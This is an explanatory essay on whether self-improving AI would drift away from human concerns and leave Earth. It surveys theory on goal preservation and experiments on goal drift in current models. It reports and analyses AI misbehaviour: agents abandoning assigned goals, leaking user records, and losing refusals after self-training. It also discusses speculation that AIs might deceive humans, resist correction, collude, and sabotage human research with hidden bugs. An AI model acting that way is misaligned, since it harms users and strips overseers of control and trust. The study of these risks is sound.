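# Would self-improving AI grow so different from humans that conflict became unlikely?

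## The argument that self-improving AI would leave humans alone

A large literature asks whether a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would harm people. One reassuring answer, which dates back at least to the early 1990s, is that an AI able to redesign itself would soon stop caring about human affairs, find better energy and materials in space, and leave Earth, making a war between machines and humans unlikely. Supporters of this view give importantly different reasons for it. Some expect the machines to acquire new interests, while others only point out that computers and human bodies thrive in different places.

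### Recursive self-improvement

The argument starts from recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system designs a more capable version of itself, which then does the same. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a feedback loop. AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, which helps produce a more capable AI that can take on more of this work. Many people use the term only for the extreme case, in which no human needs to intervene.

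In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, Wen points out that repetition alone does not make a process recursive. An AI that tunes a program a thousand times ends up with a better program. The process becomes recursive when the AI also improves how it tunes, so that the next thousand rounds go better than the last. Wen found systems that do this in limited settings, but no study that establishes unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

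By late 2026 AI companies had automated part of the work of improving AI, but people still supervised it and, according to AISI, set the research priorities. Anthropic's Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to company figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leading" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and Anthropic found no area of the work in which Claude ran fully autonomously. In its August risk report, Anthropic also said it did not believe its models had reached the point of making two years of progress in one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It reported on 5 November that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been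 growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check that figure well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On 9 November Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model fell short of the company's own threshold for a doubled pace of progress, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The next day it stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, but on the basis of the models it expects to build.

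These figures all measure speed, so they help estimate how soon a superintelligence might exist but hardly help predict its goals. AISI says of automation in general that the greater the share of research AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. An AI that did all of the research could end up determining its successor's goals as well as its abilities.

A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. A system whose final goal was to prove theorems would seek electricity only because it needed power to prove them. Drift is a change in a system's final goals over successive versions of itself, so a change in instrumental goals alone is not drift. The claim that self-improving AI would stop caring about people depends on drift, unless people never figured in its final goals to begin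 with. Several theorists instead expect goal preservation, the tendency of a goal-directed system to keep its final goals unchanged when it modifies itself.

### Moravec's banished machines

*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) gives an early version of the story, and the fullest. It forecast four generations of general-purpose robots, about a decade apart, with roughly the brainpower of a reptile, a mammal, a primate and, in the 2030s, a human. The human-level robots could accept an instruction as broad as "make a smarter robot" and would design their own successors.

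Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did not expect humans to lose control of these machines at once. He imagined fully automated companies paying heavy taxes, which would support humans in a kind of early retirement. Robots would have no vote. Their makers would build the law into them, as an elaborate version of the "Laws of Robotics" from Isaac Asimov's fiction, and would require law-abiding companies to act together against any rogue. Even so, Moravec thought the companies would come to understand their customers well enough to steer them the way adults redirect toddlers.

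In this account the machines go to space because people make it expensive for them to stay. Voters tax large and dangerous facilities on Earth. Companies competing for jaded human customers are also forced into enormous research projects, which are cheaper to run among the asteroids, where the sunlit vacuum suits electronics, though it is deadly to living tissue. Humans who want to turn themselves into machines of unlimited power have to leave too. They give up their vote, their income and the right to live on Earth in return for a severance payment.

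In Moravec's account, the goals change after the move to space. A company's research division there stays concerned with Earth as long as its parent firm is selling products on Earth. If the parent fails, the orphaned division rarely meets a situation that its inbuilt laws cover, and those laws fade as it redesigns itself without direction from human voters. Moravec calls these orphans, together with the transformed humans, "Exes". He predicts that even their values would change only to a limited extent. An Ex would constantly change its design but rarely alter its constitution of basic principles. Former companies would probably retain much of corporate law, and Exes would benefit from a reputation for decency.

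Moravec therefore offers only limited support for the view that superintelligent machines would leave of their own accord. He calls "freely compounding superintelligence" too dangerous for Earth, which is why his voters banish it. Exes sometimes clash, and those that fall behind are likely to be eaten by their neighbours, a fate he thinks may be routine for humans who set out too late. He also allows that activity in the solar system could threaten Earth, and suggests that the companies' policing duties might have to grow into a planetary defence. His abstract ends with machines working on an ever finer scale "until coarse physical nature has been converted to fine-grained purposeful thought", and he makes no exception there for Earth.

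### Versions without the banishment

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has told a similar story, without the tax collector, in talks since 2016. At a WIRED event that year, he predicted that there would be trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050 and that AI would colonise the galaxy a few million years later, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. The AIs would set their own goals and explore out of curiosity, much as scientists do, and humans would not "play a big role there".

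TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports more of Schmidhuber's reasoning, from a United Nations-backed summit in June 2017. He predicted that AI systems would learn to improve the learning algorithm itself, and would then realise that most resources lie outside the "thin film of biosphere", since Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Their expansion would begin this century, and because AIs could travel by radio at the speed of light, they would cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. His two talks differ by roughly a factor of ten on how long this would take, so the estimate is not firm. His argument relies on both new goals and physical needs. The point about sunlight gives an AI a good reason to go into space, but it would need some further reason to give up the small remainder on Earth, where it already has its machines.

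Svedic's 2015 essay argues from physical needs by comparing the habitats of humans and computers. The argument depends on niche overlap, the extent to which two populations rely on the same limited resources. If computers do best where people cannot live, the two have little to fight over, whatever their goals.

The biophysicist Gregory Stock makes a similar case in a 2026 book, *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*. In an extract from the book, *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, he writes that humans live in a thin, wet film on the surface of the Earth, while AI "abhors water", does best in a cold vacuum and would prefer space, where room is unlimited. AI therefore has no reason, on his account, to compete with us for the planet. His argument depends on the physical difference between circuits and bodies and doesn't require AI's goals to change.

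Stock adds that people are useful to AI. They build its data centres and power stations, make its chips and mine its rare earths, and they do it cheaply and with enthusiasm. That may well be true, but it is in tension with the rest of his case. An AI that relies on human miners and chip factories has strong interests on Earth. If it can manage in space without them, people are no longer useful to it, and Stock's reassurance depends entirely on space being a better place for it than Earth.

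Stock thinks that within 200 years people might seem like ants to a superintelligence, which could dispose of them "even inadvertently". He also describes a deliberate extermination, which he considers possible but pointless. In this scenario, the AI spends a century making itself indispensable for everything from power and transport to friendship, then switches itself off. Within months, 95% of the population is dead, without any physical violence. Stock does not draw this conclusion, but an AI that simply left after a century of the same dependence would also cut off these services, unless it left something running. People might find it hard to tell its departure from a deliberate extermination.

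Another version of the argument doesn't involve space. In the World of Weird Things blog post *when machines won't need us anymore*, a self-aware machine finds the human world tiresome and retreats into a virtual universe of its own making. This version relies only on the AI's goals changing. But a virtual universe runs on physical computers that use power and land, and an AI could lose all interest in people while its servers stayed where they were.

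### The argument in five steps

None of these authors supplies every part of the argument. Put together in its strongest form, it runs as follows.

1. **Self-improvement changes the AI's goals.** Over many rounds of redesign its final goals drift away from whatever its makers put there.
2. **The new goals do not concern humans.** The AI arrives at indifference, which means that it gives human welfare no weight, for or against.
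3. **The AI can meet its needs better elsewhere.** Machines and people have little niche overlap, and most energy and matter lies off Earth.
4. **The AI therefore gives up Earth.** It makes a departure: it moves its activity off the planet and also drops its claims on the planet's resources.
5. **Nothing goes wrong before it leaves.** From the day the AI becomes able to do serious damage until the day it is gone, it does none.

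Svedic and Stock try to make the argument without claims about goals. If a vacuum suits computers better than a planet does, they argue, AIs will go there whatever they care about. This avoids much speculation about the minds of superintelligences, but the argument fails for any AI whose goals still concern Earth. A system that a government built to win an election, or a company built to sell insurance, will keep dealing with people even if space suits its hardware better. Moravec recognizes this in his story, where research divisions in deep space still spend their time on Earth's markets as long as they have a parent firm to serve. The blog post has the opposite problem, because boredom with people doesn't give an AI a reason to go to space. The full argument needs both the change of goals, which removes the AI's reasons to stay, and the physical comparison, which gives it a reason to go.

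The argument starts from the claim that space holds more resources than Earth and concludes that an AI would give up Earth. This assumes that an AI able to use both would choose to use only space. A firm that opens a larger factory abroad does not always close the old one. It closes the old one if running it costs more than it earns, and an indifferent AI would presumably apply a similar test to Earth, without counting harm to the inhabitants for or against staying.

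All five steps must hold, which is also less likely than any one of them holding. Suppose a reader finds each step 80% likely, given that the ones before it hold. The probability that all five hold is then about 33%. At 90% a step, it is about 59%. These figures are illustrative, and the remaining 67% or 41% is not the chance of a catastrophe, because people could be safe for other reasons. If goals do not drift, for instance, the outcome depends on the AI's original goals, and an AI that began with a stable concern for humans would be far better for them than one that had lost interest in them.

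### Conflict and harm

The best-known objection is that humans have destroyed or displaced many animals even though those animals' minds are very unlike human minds. The people involved mostly felt no hostility; they wanted the land, the water or the food.

This objection is to the idea that cognitive distance, or how much two kinds of mind differ in ability and concerns, leads to peace. The hope that a self-improving AI would leave people alone rests largely on the idea that enough cognitive distance would end any conflict. Distance can remove some causes of conflict. Rivals often fight because they want the same things, such as rank or territory, so an AI with no interest in ruling people would have one less motive to fight them. But two minds with nothing else in common can still need the same resource, such as a river, and come into conflict over it.

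"Conflict" can mean a two-sided contest, such as a war, in which each side acts against the other's resistance. It can also mean one-sided harm, in which one party seriously damages another that cannot resist effectively, whether or not anyone intends it. The people who predict that AI will lose interest in us mostly have war in mind, or at least a hostile takeover, and they give reasons to doubt that an AI would bother with either.

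An AI could harm people without being in conflict with them. The Future of Life Institute (2017), an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced technology, gives the example of people who build a hydroelectric dam and flood the anthills in the valley without a second thought. Someone could have correctly predicted that the engineers and the ants would not go to war, because the engineers had no quarrel with ants, had no interest in what ants do, and perhaps lived far away and never came back once the dam was running. The ants drowned even though all of this was true, and the argument that AI would leave humans alone relies on the same kinds of facts. A commenter replying to *But why would the AI kill us?* says that an AI developing as fast as it can would similarly wreck the human habitat and kill many of its inhabitants incidentally.

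Unlike ants, people will be able to hit back, at least for some time. Stock imagines an AI reflecting that a human revolt would be easy to put down but might do some damage, given all the nuclear bombs around, and deciding to deceive people instead. While resistance can still hurt, a two-sided conflict remains possible, and an AI with plans of its own has a motive to disarm or mislead humanity first. Once the gap in ability is so wide that resistance makes no difference, war becomes unlikely even if the AI has neither left nor lost interest, because only one side could still fight.

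## Whether a self-improving system would keep its goals

The best-known theory of self-modifying systems predicts that they would preserve their goals, whereas the argument that AI would leave humans alone assumes that its goals would drift. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their goals from modification. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, listed the same tendency among a handful of instrumental goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would share. If they are right, an AI built to sell insurance would still have that goal after a thousand redesigns.

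### Judging a change by present goals

A system that can rewrite itself has to decide which changes to accept, and it can judge them only by the goals it has at the time. Economists represent goals with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers over its possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

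Let U be the system's present utility function, and V the one that a proposed change would install. If the system stays as it is, it will later choose the action with the highest expected U. Call that action *a*(U). If it accepts the change, it will instead choose *a*(V), the action with the highest expected V. The system making the decision still has U, so it scores both futures by U:

expected U of *a*(U) ≥ expected U of *a*(V)

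This is true by definition, because *a*(U) is whichever action scores highest on U. Changing the goal can't raise the score on U, though it leaves the score unchanged if the same action is best under both goals.

Suppose a system's final goal is to prove theorems, and it expects to prove 1,000 of them if it keeps that goal. If it switched to composing chess problems, it would compose a million but prove perhaps ten theorems. The system would reject the switch because it would judge the outcome by its current goal, under which only theorems count, even though the altered system would be doing very well by its new goal.

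Bostrom applies his claim about goal preservation only to final goals, and he thinks that for software, keeping them is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears, as long as the others pursue the same goals.

The inequality assumes that changing a system's goals affects only what it pursues, but Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions. An agent might give itself a taste for costly retaliation, and let others see it, to make its threats credible. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) credits this example to Carl Shulman. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trade with it. Some agents might also have goals about their own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate.

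Another exception, more directly relevant to humans, is that a system gains by deleting any part of its utility function that takes a lot of resources to store and is unlikely ever to matter. Rules about people could be such a part for an AI working among the asteroids, and their deletion would resemble the fading laws in Moravec's story. But a machine with so much memory would have little reason to delete the rules unless storing them took quite a lot of resources.

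### Which agents resist changing their goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument and proved that it holds only for agents of a certain design. In their model, each action both does something in the world and chooses the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step, so the agent can rewrite itself completely at any step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, weighted at a fixed fraction of the previous step's weight. They compared three designs, which differ in how the agent evaluates the future.

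| Agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Self it expects to be acting | What happens to its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have by then | Present or later self | It seeks goals that are easier to satisfy |
| Ignorant | Those it has now | Present self | It has no preference, and may change them by accident |
| Realistic | Those it has now | Later, modified self | It keeps them |

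Their example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug in the text interface lets it type a command that sets its own utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. The hedonistic agent uses the command because it guarantees the maximum total utility, which playing chess well can't. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, that maximum is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent values typing the command and leaving it alone equally, because it doesn't foresee any effect on its later moves. The realistic agent foresees that it would win fewer games if every position satisfied it. It judges that outcome by its current goal of winning, so it doesn't use the command.

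Everitt and colleagues proved that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to will also be optimal by the original utility function. Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. An agent therefore keeps its goals only if it both foresees how a modification will change its behaviour and judges the result by its current goals.

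The theorem applies only if the agent knows the consequences of every self-modification, and a system planning a far more capable successor is unlikely to know them. It also doesn't rule out that the realistic agent might tamper with its evidence, for instance by making the chessboard program report wins that never happened. A realistic agent also protects a badly chosen goal as firmly as a good one, so it would resist designers who tried to correct a mistake.

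The hedonistic agent gives the departure argument some support, because it abandons its original goal on purpose. Everitt and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning, which trains systems on a numerical reward, can create an incentive to do this. But in their worst case, the agent ends up caring only about surviving to enjoy its guaranteed reward, which makes it quite different from a curious explorer heading for the asteroid belt.

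All of this assumes that a system has a utility function. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that living things do not, because their values come from many separate mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different situations. The paper concludes that no single function could combine these values, and that value systems in general are too complex and too implicit for the mathematics of utility functions to describe. An AI with similarly complex values might have no definite utility function by which to reject a change.

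Omohundro argues that a self-improving system would make its preferences consistent. If it preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it could travel in circles forever, wasting resources without ending up anywhere better. Bostrom is less sure that agents would remove every inconsistency, since an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit an inconsistency has little to gain by removing it. Even if Omohundro is right, many different utility functions could fit the same inconsistent preferences, and choosing one could itself change what the system pursues. The system would then preserve the resulting goals, which may differ from what its makers intended.

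### Why a successor is hard to trust

Even a system that tries to keep its goals may be unable to tell whether a successor would share them. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found an obstacle to this approval in mathematical logic.

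A self-improving system might act only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that an action is safe. If it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, it can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a more capable machine will find actions that the original system hasn't thought of. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. Since both reason from the same axioms, this amounts to proving that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion.

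A theorem by the logician Martin Löb blocks the proof. For any claim P, a consistent system of this kind can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can already prove P itself. A system that proved this guarantee for every claim could therefore prove every claim, including both that a given reactor is safe and that it isn't. So a consistent system cannot prove that everything an equally strong successor proves is true. It can prove this for a successor with weaker axioms, which can do the same for a still weaker one, but self-improvement should not require each successor to have weaker axioms than the last.

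The obstacle is less serious for systems that accept high probability instead of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, and sketches some positive results. In the simplest, an agent chooses its entire policy in advance, in a world where only its outward behaviour affects its success. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and his co-authors find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes a single calculation at the start and so never has to trust a later self. Realistic agents have to make new decisions as situations arise, without having predicted them all.

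For agents that decide case by case, Demski and colleagues' first proof has to assume that the agent is not caught in a coordination failure with its own later choices. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for better ones. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note that builds on their paper, relaxes one of the replacements. Its calculation shows that any error in predicting later choices carries over to the final guarantee without growing. The guarantee becomes complete only if that error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

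An AI that wants to become more capable may therefore have to accept some risk to its goals, but those goals won't necessarily change. People often trust their successors without proof, and that trust is sometimes justified.

### How goals could change anyway

The simplest way for a self-improving system to lose its goals is to copy them badly. Bostrom gives the example of a human brain recreated in software, whose values could be corrupted during copying or later enhancement. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) details a related problem for present-day AI. A neural network's goals are spread over billions of numerical parameters that nobody can fully interpret, so an AI could not simply paste its goals into a stronger model.

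A self-improving system could try to keep its goals by reusing the formula that its makers used to score it in training. But systems often learn to pursue something that only coincided with a good score. Salib cites an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training, keys were always scarcer than chests. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

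Salib applies this to a machine that its makers rewarded for producing paper clips and that came to value bending metal. The machine trains a successor with the same reward formula, but the successor finds that casting is quicker than bending and comes to value casting instead. The successor is an improvement according to the formula but a failure according to the first machine's values. Experiments on current language models can show how readily training shifts a system's goals, while Salib argues that an AI doing the training would face the same difficulty as human developers.

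An exact copy avoids retraining, but it can still end up competing with the original. If a machine's goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", the "I" in its copy's goal refers to the copy, so the two compete for metal. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself.

Goals can also change when a system revises its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its physics with quantum theory, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description. Its old goal no longer has a clear meaning, so the agent has to translate it before it can act on it.

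De Blanc proposes a way to translate an agent's goals from its old model of the world to a new one. The agent looks for the mapping between the two models that lets each predict the other's behaviour and observations as closely as possible, then values each new state according to the old states it corresponds to. He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four positions until it discovers that there are five. The best mapping his program found in ten runs gave full value to the new right-hand end and none to the other positions, which is what most people would expect.

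The example works well partly because the end of a corridor is easy to recognise. The same mapping matches the new middle position about half to the second old position and half to the third, so an agent that had wanted to stand in the second position would now give about half as much value to a place its original goal never mentioned. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it becomes impractical for large models. An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theories change, but it might then manipulate those inputs and ignore the world.

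A system that tries to preserve its goals has strong reason to translate them faithfully, but the old goals may not determine which translation is faithful. "Protect humans" could easily have this problem. Moravec's story includes people who have turned themselves into machines, and a rule written for biological bodies would not establish whether they count as human.

### Selection among many systems

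The goals that prevail among AIs could change even if every individual AI kept its own. Schmidhuber argues this in an interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011). He expects many users to plug in many different utility functions once somebody publishes a practical recipe for self-improving AI. In his view, physics and the supply of resources will then determine which of these help their AIs multiply. As for which values are good, he says that "the survivors will define this in hindsight".

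Schmidhuber also designed one of the clearest theoretical examples of goal preservation. His Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its present utility function. In a world full of Gödel machines, the prevailing goals could still change greatly, because some machines would spread faster than others.

A goal that gives AIs even a small advantage in copying themselves can take over a population. Suppose that one AI in a thousand has a goal that makes it multiply 10% faster than the rest in every round of copying. It and its copies make up about half the population after 73 rounds and 99.9% after 145. This isn't strictly drift, since no system's goals have changed, but the effect on people living alongside the AIs would be much the same. Selection would probably favor goals that make AIs good at gathering resources,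 which is worrying for people because the closest resources are on Earth.

The argument holds only if competition lasts. A commenter on the interview noticed that this conflicts with another of Schmidhuber's views. He thought it likely that, at some point in the next few decades, an AI would improve itself to vastly superhuman intelligence within hours or days. The first system to do so might stop the others before selection had much effect.

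### An AI that declines to improve itself

Salib's main argument is that a system might prefer not to build a successor if it can't be sure the successor will share its goals. People worry about creating a more capable machine with goals unlike their own, and an AI considering an upgrade has the same reason to worry. Salib describes AIs as "fearing" their successors, but means only that they would act as if they did.

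Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and making an improved version share its goals. He thinks they will probably arrive in that order, since most people can follow the argument about danger, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has worked out how to align it. An AI of roughly human ability would then understand the risk but be unable to remove it, and Salib predicts that progress would plateau, "at least if AIs have their way".

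The record so far does not clearly test that prediction, because people were still directing the research at Anthropic when its progress sped up. Salib accepts that humans may continue anyway. He suggests that AIs might then resist together, perhaps by showing one another their code to make agreements reliable, and might sabotage human research with corrupted data and hidden bugs.

An AI that refused to improve itself would avoid changing its goals through self-improvement, but it probably wouldn't become a superintelligence or leave Earth. It would stay here at roughly human ability, with a motive to interfere in what people were doing. If it later learned how to build successors that shared its goals, it could improve as much as it wanted without those goals changing.

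A system's goals would therefore drift through self-improvement only if it upgraded itself before it knew how to preserve them. It might do so because it doesn't see the danger, because people make it upgrade, or because it judges the risk worth taking.

### Twenty upgrades

Accepting an upgrade that might change its goal can maximise expected utility even for a system that pursues only its present goal. Suppose an upgrade would multiply the system's ability by ten but carries a 5% risk of losing the goal. Assume that the value the system achieves is proportional to its ability, and that a successor with a different goal would achieve nothing the present system values. If declining the upgrade is worth 1, accepting it is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so the system accepts.

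Suppose each upgrade carries a 5% risk that a self-improving system will lose its original goal, and the system accepts another upgrade after every success. If the risks are independent and a lost goal never returns, the chance that the original goal survives falls below half at the fourteenth upgrade and is about 36% (0.95^20) after twenty. The system will probably end up with different standards. By its original standards, accepting every upgrade is still no mistake, because the small chance of enormous success outweighs the larger chance of failure on average.

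On these assumptions, a tenfold upgrade is worth accepting at any risk of goal change below 90%. Even if the changed successor used its tenfold ability to work against the old goal, accepting a 5% risk would still be worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. The caution Salib describes makes more sense for a system that can already nearly satisfy its goal. If the system expects to succeed with probability 98% as it is, it should decline an upgrade with the same 5% risk, which would lower that probability to 95% even if success were certain whenever the goal survived.

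The system should also consider waiting. If more checking would cut the risk from 5% to 0.1%, the expected value of the upgrade would rise from 9.5 to 9.99, or by about 5%. That justifies a delay unless waiting would lose the system more than 5% of what it hopes to achieve, which might happen if a rival were close behind. Bostrom singles out the chance to become the first superintelligence as a case where an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly. Such competition would make hasty upgrades more likely, and therefore goal drift too.

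The 36% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the risks are independent. If there were instead a 5% chance that the system's method of transferring goals is unsound and fails at the first upgrade, and a 95% chance that it always works, the goal would have a 95% chance of surviving all twenty upgrades. The figure depends just as heavily on the level of risk. With independent risks of 1% per upgrade, the goal would have about an 82% chance of surviving all twenty. Raising that to 95% would require a risk of no more than about one in 390 per upgrade.

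The risk may also fall as the system gets better at checking its successors, although those successors would be harder to check. If the risk starts at 5% and halves with every upgrade, the goal survives with probability 90%, and about half of the total risk comes from the first upgrade. Most drift would then happen early, while the systems were still fairly weak and people might still notice. Later upgrades would not undo the drift, because a successor with new goals would try to keep them, as Salib replied to critics who thought an AI could simply reverse a bad change.

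## What tests of current AI systems show about changing goals

In experiments, current AI systems have abandoned goals people assigned them and have often become less safe after modifying themselves. The experiments haven't shown a system losing interest in people. None reproduces the situation in the argument, where an AI redesigns itself many times without human correction, but several test part of it.

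Researchers can't observe a system's final goals directly, so they infer them from its behaviour. One useful check is to remove whatever changed the behaviour, such as a misleading message or a stored memory, and see whether the old behaviour returns. If it does, the final goals probably never changed.

### Losing an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out long tasks) would stick to a goal. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund. The operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, gave it the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent then received news reports and emails encouraging the opposite goal, but no order to switch. A drift score measured how far it shifted, from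 0 (no shift compared with a run without this pressure) to 1 (the largest possible shift).

All four models drifted from their goals. With a simple prompt, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. Drift fell significantly when the agent was told in the prompt that this was its "one and only goal".

Another version of the test looked for early signs of an instrumental goal turning into a final one. The agents first had to make money as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch back to cutting emissions directly. The longer they had spent making money, the worse they generally did at switching back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, as its purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, although it sometimes kept a few of the stocks it had bought to make money.

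Arike and colleagues think the agents were mostly copying the pattern of their earlier actions, though they call the evidence for this only suggestive. An agent that keeps buying polluting companies because it has been buying them may have formed a habit without gaining a new final goal. The experiment tested only goals that came from a prompt, so it could not have detected a deeper change.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found almost no drift, except in GPT-4o mini, an older model included for comparison. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini partway through and could see its drifting decisions, several continued the drift. In the hardest version, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly,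 but failed to sell what their predecessor had bought. A self-improving AI might well pass its records to its successor, which could then inherit its mistakes even if the successor's own training were sound.

AI agents can drift more readily toward some values than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming tasks and an instruction to favour one value over another, while comments in the code argued for the other value. When the instruction put speed ahead of a security check and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth task. It showed little drift when the two values were swapped.

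Two of the three models drifted mainly towards security or privacy, which protect people. The third, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from privacy and exported user records without anonymising them. Saebo and colleagues tested only three pairs of values, in small and rather contrived projects, but their results suggest that values from training can outlast an instruction that conflicts with them. If either the trained value or the instruction is close to a final goal, it is more likely to be the trained value, and in these tests the trained values mostly concerned human interests.

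### Systems that modify themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied AI systems that change their own parameters, memories, tools or ways of working. The closest to self-improvement were models that invented coding problems and trained themselves by solving them. All of these models did worse on standard safety tests after this training. In the two models tracked over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. One plausible explanation is that the training rewarded solving problems and did nothing to maintain the models' habit of refusing harmful requests.

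A brief round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Because the models' parameters had changed, this is better evidence of altered goals than an agent's response to a misleading email. The models became less restrained and did more of what users asked, including harmful things. That is bad for the potential victims, but it is hardly a loss of interest in human affairs.

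Memory alone could have a similar effect. A coding agent wrote down lessons from three rounds of software tasks. When it could see those notes, it refused only 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Refusals rose to 66.9% when the researchers told it to treat the notes as reference material and decide for itself. In a separate test, leading models that could see records of past successes acted against the interests of users or their employers in more than 60% of cases. When a patient had been shot, one model offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Without the records, no model did anything unsafe, so the models' final goals had probably not changed.

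*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with otherwise similar assistants that could not. In the headline result, the self-modifying assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the others failed none. However, the researchers had searched for tasks that produced this contrast. Across all the tasks the search generated, the self-modifying assistants failed 1,105 times in 3,435 attempts (32%) and the others 833 times (24%). Even this smaller gap may be overstated, because the search kept revising tasks to make only the self-modifying assistant fail.

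The failures were mostly those of an overeager assistant. Some assistants shared private details with the wrong person or skipped a confirmation, and one built a tool that hid sensitive information only on request. The self-modifying assistants became more careless about such limits, but they also completed more of the selected tasks (47.2% against 35.7%).

### A hundred rewrites

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) reports the experiment with the most rounds of self-modification. Six models rewrote their own system prompts, testing each draft in conversation before adopting it. Most of the 54 runs had a limit of 20 rounds, and one went on for 101. The models' parameters did not change, so each new version was the same model with different instructions.

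In a third of the runs, the models had no assigned goal and could use the tools however they liked. These runs come closest to showing what a system would choose for itself. The 134 prompts the models wrote contained no words related to domination, deception or power-seeking. On average, 72% of a run's prompts mentioned the user, compared with 99% when the task was to create a "better" version of the model.

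That figure fell to 31% when the task was to make the model happier. One Claude Sonnet 4.5 run ended with the eight-word prompt "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." This is the closest any of these experiments comes to an AI turning away from people, but the models were following instructions to make the model happier and not the user. Mentions of people in general were about as common as in the other runs, and "thinking together" still involves someone else.

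Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in most runs of every model, and Stroganov found that they survived even GPT-4o's 101-round run. But in 22 of the 54 runs, words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty appeared in one prompt and were missing from a later one. The words in a prompt are also weak evidence of how a model behaves. At 20 points in the 101-round run, GPT-4o, acting as a blind judge, could not reliably tell answers written under the new prompt from answers written under the old one. Its values may have seemed stable partly because a hundred rewrites had changed so little.

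GPT-5.1 had adopted each later version of itself as an improvement, but in blind comparisons it preferred the earlier version's answers eight times and the later version's three times, with seven ties. A system must judge its successors accurately to preserve its goals, and GPT-5.1 failed to do so even when the successor was the same model with a longer prompt.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

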